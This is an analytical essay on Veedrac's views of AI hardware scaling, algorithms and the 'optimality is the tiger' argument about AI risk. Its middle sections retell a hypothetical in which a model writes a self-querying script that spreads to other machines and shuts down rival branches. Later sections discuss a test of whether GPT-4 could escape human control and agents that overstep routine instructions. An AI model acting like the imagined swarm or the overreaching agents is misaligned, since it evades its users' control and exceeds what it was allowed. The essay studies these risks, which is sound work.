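Holding the type of arithmetic fixed recovers some of it. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors and does up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H100 is about the same size, but has 80 billion transistors and does 989 trillion operations. Density therefore grew 1.5-fold. Clock speed grew about 1.3-fold, for a combined factor of a little over 1.9, but performance grew 3.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, Veedrac's rule accounts for a bit more than half of the improvement and chip design for the rest. The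 B200 of 2024 has 208 billion transistors and does about 2,250 trillion operations, slightly fewer per transistor than the H100. So at this precision, the large gain from design came only once, much as Veedrac had said about the move to specialised hardware.

Data centres have gained more computing capacity from growing larger than from better chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. If both trends hold, about 70% of the growth in capacity comes from building sites that use more power. The other 30% comes from doing more calculation per joule, which includes better transistors and chip design.

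This makes money a more pressing limit than physics. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* reported that capital spending by data-centre developers rose by two-thirds in the 2025 financial year, with a similar rise expected for 2026. If American AI investment kept growing that fast, it would pass 10% of GDP in about four years. Investors already have some doubts, and three of the four largest cloud companies lost market value after reporting their latest earnings. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year, and a faster build-out would probably require dramatic economic changes. Veedrac was right that spending could grow enormously, but it can't grow at this rate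 for another decade.

#### Algorithms, and the Yudkowsky-Hanson debate

The second step, from calculation to capability, also depends on algorithms. Their share is harder to separate because some algorithms are useful only on large computers, and people build large computers only when they have something to run on them. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed from 2008 onwards about how much algorithms matter compared with hardware. Yudkowsky expected that an AI could improve itself until it was far smarter than humans, perhaps within weeks or hours. He thought this would depend mostly on algorithms, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

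*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong review of the debate's predictions, sides with Hanson on this point. The modern boom in neural networks dates from 2012, when the makers of AlexNet, an image classifier, wrote it to run on GPUs, which let them train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning runs doubled every six months. Some commenters objected. One thought researchers in 2008 would have got a long way on their own hardware if somebody had sent them the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Another recalled estimates that algorithms were improving considerably faster than computing power was growing.

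The review puts Hanson slightly ahead. It credits Yudkowsky with seeing that nobody would get far by typing facts into a database, and Hanson with expecting improvements to spread easily from one AI project to another. Veedrac commented that the review was fair but that Yudkowsky "largely comes off better". Veedrac thought Yudkowsky's arguments could be repaired, apart from a few major mistakes, including the one about large neural networks. Veedrac didn't know how to defend Hanson's position well, and acknowledged that the comment didn't explain why.

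This seems too generous to Yudkowsky, at least about hardware. If a desktop computer could run a human-level mind, the number of wafers $10 billion buys would hardly matter. Veedrac assumes in the 2021 essay that it matters a great deal, which is closer to Hanson's view. Yudkowsky's views on what a superhuman AI would do are easier to repair, because they don't depend on how large a computer it needs.

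### Putting a date on it

A reader commenting on the 2021 essay asked for hardware forecasts that could help predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Veedrac declined, saying that hardware would improve less in the 2020s than spending might vary, so a better hardware forecast wouldn't narrow the date much. Veedrac's predictions for beyond about 2030 had no firm dates.

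Veedrac also argued that long-term hardware progress hardly matters if networks of the current kind need only reach about the scale of the brain. If they need something more, nobody knows how much hardware that would take, so there is no target to forecast. Veedrac still thought that AI systems kept gaining relevant abilities as they grew, and that a long hardware roadmap meant this would continue until scaling stopped working or produced general intelligence. The first reason has held up especially well, since the four companies' spending grew about 1.8-fold in one year.

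Veedrac was similarly cautious about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Veedrac had offered a commenter called LGS a bet on the model's abilities, thinking LGS expected it to fail a question about intersection points, and had asked for a version of the bet that left less to chance. Afterwards Veedrac wanted to try a page of further questions before judging the model. LGS complained that people on LessWrong never seem to find a new model disappointing and lengthen their AI timelines. LGS argued that this can't be rational, because someone who can predict how the evidence will change their view should already have changed it.

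Veedrac replied that people should expect to shorten their timelines around releases and lengthen them when nothing comes out. If an impressive release has a one-in-ten chance each month, small shifts later in the expected date over nine quiet months can offset one large shift earlier after a release. Veedrac's own most likely date had also gradually moved later for a time.

LGS accepted this for the usual case, but answered that GPT-4 had come out roughly when people expected, so they could learn little from the release itself and should ask whether the model was better than they had thought. This is a good reply. LGS also gave three examples of disappointments that people had ignored. Around 2016, many expected self-driving vehicles to put truck drivers out of work within five years. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, stopped being superhuman once its makers corrected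 the unfair way it clicked. The third was that OpenAI had tried hard to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and failed, which LGS took as evidence for longer timelines. That example is now weak, because in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

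## Why Veedrac puts the danger in optimality and not in agents

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* opens with a developer who seems to have built a very capable AI without anything that would make it dangerous. The system is a text predictor like GPT-3 but much better. It is tuned to answer questions, and its intuition is a standard deviation or two beyond that of any human who has ever lived. The developer finds six limits on the system reassuring.

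The model has no wants, since training gave it no reason to gather resources or become a better thinker. It doesn't plan, since it keeps no memory between uses and one pass through its network is equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of human thought. Its ideas are good but simple enough for people to check, because its discoveries don't accumulate. It learned from both fact and fiction and has no preference for acting on the real world. It doesn't know what day it is or who is using it, so any disastrous plan it produced would get the details wrong. Its network is a collection of special-purpose tricks, with no compact general reasoner.

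Veedrac interrupts the story here to ask readers which of these limits fails. Veedrac complains that people who worry about limited models rarely describe a specific failure, and that people who think such models are too weak to be dangerous rarely say how strong they would have to be. One commenter, answering before reading further, argued that the characters a model imitates do have wants, and that the model can use its own earlier output as a memory. Veedrac replied that a model able to do this would still have to start doing it, and almost none of its training text encourages it to.

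### A request for paperclips

Some days later the user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a shell script, a short list of commands for the computer to run. The script queries a language model for ideas. For each idea, it queries the model again for code to carry it out, and runs that code immediately. Every query starts with a note that it belongs to a script for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that the model can be queried again in the same way.

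None of this requires a hidden motive. The model only had to recognise that language models can write simple programs, and that the helpful assistant it was imitating would know this. It has no information about how the user is running it, so it makes up a name for the command that calls it. The script printed in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also misspells a variable, so running it would prompt the model for code to implement a blank suggestion. That is probably Veedrac's slip and not part of the story, but it shows how such a script could fail.

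The user reads the script, thinks of the thousands of emails it might send or the dozen Amazon orders it might place, and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the user had. The code might simply crash, or it might place a lot of orders and do no lasting harm. But the output of one query might also include a note that the parts of the script are badly coordinated, and a suggestion to measure the remaining time and pass it on to later queries. The next query can't change the script already running, so it has to write a new version of the whole script. New versions lead to further improvements. They inspect the computer they are running on and find in its command history how to reach other machines. Soon a swarm of programs is querying the model, and many duplicate each other's work. Then one branch starts saving its results in a database, which makes it much better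 organised than the rest, and it shuts the others down.

A reader asked how one branch could stop another. Veedrac said a branch could use the ordinary command for ending a program, since everything runs with the same permissions. Another reader asked why a model with no conception of itself would think about its role in an agent. Veedrac replied that the model doesn't have to believe anything about itself. Its prompt describes a system trying to get paperclips, and a competent continuation has to fit what such a system would do next.

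The swarm ends up with most of what the model lacked, including a goal, which comes from the note at the top of each query, and a memory, which is stored in the database. The model itself is no smarter than before and still has no goals of its own, so the developer's assurances about it were all true.

Many steps still have to go right. Veedrac argues that a sufficiently smart model can foresee program failures even in ten seconds of thought, and that only one branch has to survive. Having many branches helps against accidents that hit them separately, but not if the model isn't good enough at this kind of programming, because then every branch fails for the same reason.

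### The argument without the story

Without the paperclips, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training on a wide range of text makes a model good at answering requests in general, including requests unlike any it has seen.
2. The very best answers to a broad request include powerful means, which can do a great deal besides what the user asked for.
3. Agents are the most accessible of these means, because a few lines of text can set one going.
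4. A model offers such an answer because the answer is good, so removing the model's wants doesn't remove the answer.
5. So a model with no goals can still hand its user something deadly.

Most accounts of AI risk give agency a more central role than Veedrac does. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an overview by a researcher at the group Convergence, uses Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which agentic systems cause a catastrophe by seeking power in ways nobody intended. Veedrac's argument is compatible with this model, but Veedrac adds that an agent can emerge even when the developer took care not to build one.

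In the essay, Veedrac goes further and writes that "all models are going to kill you with agents", whatever they start out as. This claim needs more than the five steps, because somebody has to use the dangerous answer and keep using answers like it. To support it, Veedrac imagines a user who keeps ruling out dangerous options. The user forbids the model to call itself, and it suggests calling a different model. The user asks only for advice on a paperclip factory, and the advice leads to self-replicating nanotechnology that the user controls but that could kill everyone if it received the wrong string of bits. The user then sticks to ordinary technology, which improves computers so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI. By this last step, the argument applies to nearly all technical progress, and little of it is specific to AI. Veedrac adds that these risks may be more manageable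 than those from AI proper.

The comparison with human history is more persuasive. Veedrac grants that a few people may want everyone to die, but thinks they are too small a part of humanity to have brought it so close to nuclear annihilation or engineered viruses. People discovered the secrets of DNA while pursuing useful knowledge, not as part of a long terrorist plan to end the human race, and the dangerous means came with that knowledge. This is good evidence that optimising for harmless things brings harmful ones within reach, but weaker evidence about systems without goals, since people have goals and so do the armies and governments that build the weapons.

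#### Dogs, bombs and dumplings

Veedrac explained in the comments that being an agent is mainly a way to use power, not the source of it. A dog is an agent because it has goals and pursues them, but this doesn't make it dangerous. A nuclear weapon has a lot of optimality for its purpose but isn't an agent. A best-fit line on a chart is optimal and doesn't do anything.

One commenter objected that most outputs of extreme optimisation are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous equipment, but the result is only a number on paper. The commenter concluded that the process of optimising is dangerous but its outputs aren't. Veedrac thought the number was safe because numbers allow so few possibilities, which leaves little room for optimality. The Newton-Raphson method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by repeatedly following the curve's slope, is an optimising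 process that is safe for the same reason. But the shortest program that would get the wood measured could be dangerous, because a program can do almost anything. Veedrac said that a sufficiently optimised book would end the world, and so would a baseball optimised for speed, though one could safely optimise a dumpling to weigh exactly a kilogram.

The commenter then suggested that this happens because human life depends on a huge number of conditions staying within narrow ranges, such as the share of oxygen in the air, and pushing anything to an extreme tends to push some of the others out of range. Veedrac agreed, and added that the extremely fast baseball would also give off extreme amounts of radiation. The commenter also called a perfectly optimised world a random draw from all the ways the earth could be, which is too strong. How much the rest of the world changes depends on how the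 optimiser reaches its target, and a careful cook can get quite close to a kilogram without disturbing anything else.

### Whether optimisation and agency come apart

Another reader summarised the essay as claiming that agency is orthogonal to optimisation power, so a system could have any amount of either regardless of the other. Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. One critic replied that the claim was clearly false on any reasonable definitions, because one has to think while carrying out a plan and not only while making it. The critic argued that picturing an agent merely executing a finished plan will make people very confused about realistic systems. The critic also thought the essay read more like a story than an argument.

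Veedrac answered that nothing in the story plans every step in advance. The model produces each action when asked, based on what has happened so far. Producing a good next action is optimisation power, and sending it out into the world is agency. The critic admitted not having read the essay very carefully, but stood by the objection.

Veedrac is right that suggesting good actions is different from taking them. A chess engine can suggest a strong move in every position while a person decides whether to play it. But the critic's point also applies to how a system learns to suggest good actions, and Veedrac's answer doesn't help much there. In a messy world, a system may have to practise acting and find out what happens before it can make good suggestions. If so, developers would find it hard to build a system that makes good suggestions without also building an agent.

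The commenter who thought Yudkowsky equated optimality with agency therefore read the story as one where a somewhat coherent optimiser stumbles into a fully coherent one, which needn't inherit its goals. Veedrac replied that Yudkowsky distinguishes optimality from agency, drawing on a passage where Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-5, trained on human text and then on human ratings, would ever learn the deep patterns of thought behind science. The same commenter said the developer was already wrong to rely on the model's deficiencies for safety, since a larger version would lack them. Veedrac said that most of the limits come from how the model works, not from its size. Veedrac also suspected that the real world would have to accept systems that would be deadly only if they were all-powerful.

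A commenter made a more technical objection to Veedrac's claim that training gives the model "a small sliver" of "general optimality." The commenter called general optimality a fake concept because no program can compress every book in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books. Veedrac said this misused the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. dkirmani replied that general optimality is real only relative to the books one cares about. Veedrac accepted this point but called it empty, because someone who cared about every book equally would be in a world where they could learn nothing about one observation from any other.

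That answers the general complaint, but dkirmani also argued more narrowly that a model might be generally good at the sort of text found on the internet without being good at searching for new designs. Veedrac didn't answer that directly, and the story depends on the model giving answers well beyond those in its training text.

The best objection may be one that Veedrac raises in the essay itself. In the true ending nobody runs the code, which suggests that systems without goals are much safer. Veedrac concedes that people would find it harder to refuse if an intelligent agent were working to get the code run. So agency affects how often dangerous answers cause harm, even if it isn't what makes them dangerous. One commenter replied, half in jest, that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. Veedrac didn't want the only lesson to be that people shouldn't run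 code from neural networks, because text can affect the world in many other ways.

### Likely text and the best answer

Another gap in the story is that a text predictor learns to produce likely text, not the best answer. According to *Janus Simulators*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, a user asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The first time, the model was only continuing a text in which someone asks a question. If Veedrac's model worked like this, it might have answered the second request for paperclips with the address of another shop.

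Veedrac partly addresses the gap. In the story, the developer has tuned the model to answer well, and the prompt describes it as smart, helpful, concise and truthful. But Veedrac also writes that nothing ever optimised the model to give answers so much better than those it trained on. The model must therefore generalise from ordinarily good answers to extraordinarily good ones. It might, but Veedrac assumes this without arguing for it.

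Developers have since done much to close the gap by rewarding models for solving problems and passing tests, which pushes the models towards the best answer rather than the most likely one. Veedrac's assumption therefore fits current models better than it fit GPT-3. But much of this training also has the model work through many steps with tools and rewards it for finishing, which makes it more of an agent. The story depends on a model that gives very good answers without agency, and such models have become harder to find.

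#### Simulators and the hash

The story about the dumb answer comes from janus, the pseudonymous writer who named the simulator view in September 2022. On this view, a language model is something like a law of physics for text, and it simulates the characters in the text. The characters may have goals, but the model doesn't care which characters it simulates or whether they succeed. janus cites Veedrac for the point that a model can do what a deadly agent would do without caring about the consequences. Veedrac's view complements janus's account of how a model without goals can produce agents by explaining why such a model isn't safe.

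Veedrac did object to taking the word "simulator" literally, in a comment under Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The example was a text that gives a cryptographic hash and then the phrase it was computed from. A hash is a scrambled string that is easy to compute from a phrase but practically impossible to turn back into one. A simulator could produce convincing texts of this kind by choosing a phrase before writing anything, then writing its hash followed by the phrase. A predictor has no way to determine which phrase a given text will contain, so it does best by treating each character of the hash as random and then writing an unrelated phrase. Veedrac argued that training would select against the simulator's trick even if a model started out using it.

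David Johnston, another commenter, asked what would happen if the model could guess the phrase, since raising its chance of a correct hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ would still improve its predictions a little. Veedrac agreed in principle for phrases that are predictable enough, but said that in practice training would favour guessing each character with a chance of 1 in 64. Johnston was satisfied in the end, as he had mainly wanted to clarify where this kind of training is at a disadvantage.

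The example also counts against the paperclip story, although Veedrac doesn't use it that way. A random hash followed by an unrelated phrase is nearly the best prediction available, but it is useless to somebody who wants a matching pair. The script would be likely only from a system that was optimal at answering, which is different from being optimal at prediction.

#### Whether a transformer looks ahead

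Gwern and Veedrac disagreed about whether such training optimizes a transformer only for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Gwern held that if a transformer appears to take later tokens into account, it does so solely to predict the next one better, because training scores only that prediction. Veedrac said this was true of only a tiny part of the network. What the earlier layers compute at one position also feeds into the predictions at later positions, so training adjusts those layers to be useful there too. Gwern asked what those layers were supposed to be informative about, if not the next token.

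Gwern and Veedrac were partly describing the same thing in different ways. The score is a sum of next-token scores, as Gwern said, but a single computation can contribute to many of them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* supports Veedrac on the mechanism, explaining that training signals flow back through the transformer's attention connections and reward accuracy over the whole sequence. The model may therefore prepare at one word for what it will need later, which weakens the assurance that it can't think beyond one pass. But ordinary pretraining doesn't reward the model for choosing words that make the following text easier to predict, because the next word always comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted.

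### Oracles, tools and simulators

Veedrac's argument applies differently to the proposed safe designs depending on what they can output. An oracle that answers any question in any form can output a dangerous answer. Its user can still reject a bad answer, which works when the answer is a script short enough to read in a few moments. But Yudkowsky told Ngo that this hardly works for plans that call for nanomachines.

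A route planner is a safer tool because the best possible route is still only a route. The same reasoning suggests that Bengio's Scientist AI is safer when it estimates the risk of another system's action than when it does open-ended science, since a probability is as narrow an output as the measurement of the wood. A simulator's indifference to what it simulates does little to make it safe. It will simulate a brilliant programmer as readily as a cautious assistant, and anyone can run the working code that the simulated programmer writes.

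### What changed in the later versions

In a later comment, Veedrac said that the essay was aimed at attempts to block particular means, and that a well-aligned system, one that actually shared its makers' values, "simply won't make the choices" that the story's model made. One commenter under the essay had suggested such a block, with human raters teaching a model not to write code that calls itself. This would stop the paperclip script but not the nanotechnology.

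The comment makes the position more hopeful, but if sharing human values would have stopped the model from offering the script, then something like a system's wants does matter. On this version of the position, giving a system good wants might be enough to prevent the danger, even though removing bad ones isn't.

In May 2024 Veedrac restated the wider argument in a reply to Rohit Krishnan, who had listed ways AI could go wrong and asked which parts of the traditional view the list left out. Veedrac answered that a superintelligent AI is by definition very good at selecting for outcomes. Selecting for some things trades away others, and stronger selection trades away more, possibly including human lives. Veedrac argued that this is hard to prevent because nobody can give an AI preferences that survive even trivial pressure, and because almost any goal gives an AI reason to keep its influence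 over the world. When Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked what trivial pressure meant, Veedrac gave the example of a moderately smart person trying a few prompts to make the system do something else.

The claim about trade-offs depends on whether the goals compete for the same resources. Suppose someone picks the factory design with the highest output from a thousand candidates. If pollution varies independently of output, the chosen design will on average be no dirtier than the others. It will tend to be dirtier if controlling pollution uses up money or machinery that could have gone into production. Such competition is plausible for a superintelligence remaking the world, since nearly everything people value takes matter, energy or time, but it may hardly arise when a modest system answers a small question.

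In the 2024 reply, Veedrac also describes a system that is "trying to do a thing" and is good at it. Veedrac compares it to Stockfish, a chess engine that one can know line by line and still lose to, because it actively selects for winning. In 2022, Veedrac was careful to say that the model wasn't trying to become an agent and that nothing was really trying to kill anyone. The two versions don't contradict each other, since the swarm in the 2022 story also tries to get paperclips by the end. But the 2024 version is much closer to the traditional argument about agents, so evidence for it isn't necessarily evidence for the claim about optimality.

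### What current agents can show

The user in the story was careful, but people since have been much less careful. Programmers now routinely run code that a model wrote, and let a model assign work to other instances of itself. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a programmer describes agents doing things that would get a human fired immediately, and jokes that the natural response is to start a thousand more of them. The objection to Veedrac that nobody sensible would run the script is therefore much less convincing now than it was in 2022.

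Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran something close to a trial of the script. It put the model in a simple loop where it could run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, to see whether it could escape human control. It couldn't, which fits the outcome in which the script crashes. Today's agents do far more, yet their loops are still simple compared with the models inside them. This supports Veedrac's view that the loop contributes little of the power.

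In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had overreached on routine instructions, and said this might be benign over-persistence. This overreach could come from a goal the agent picked up in training or from incoherence, and a single incident isn't enough to tell which. Running the same task many times would help to distinguish them. If the agent oversteps in the same direction each time, and finds new ways to do it when someone blocks the old ones, it looks goal-directed, but if its mistakes go in different directions, it is probably incoherent.

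Neither result would tell us much about Veedrac's claim, because developers train these systems to choose and carry out actions. Harm done by such an agent could be explained by either its agency or its optimality. A fairer test would take models trained only to answer questions, with answers of varying quality, and run each one in the same crude loop. If Veedrac is right, the models that give better answers would be more dangerous, even though none of them had been trained to act.
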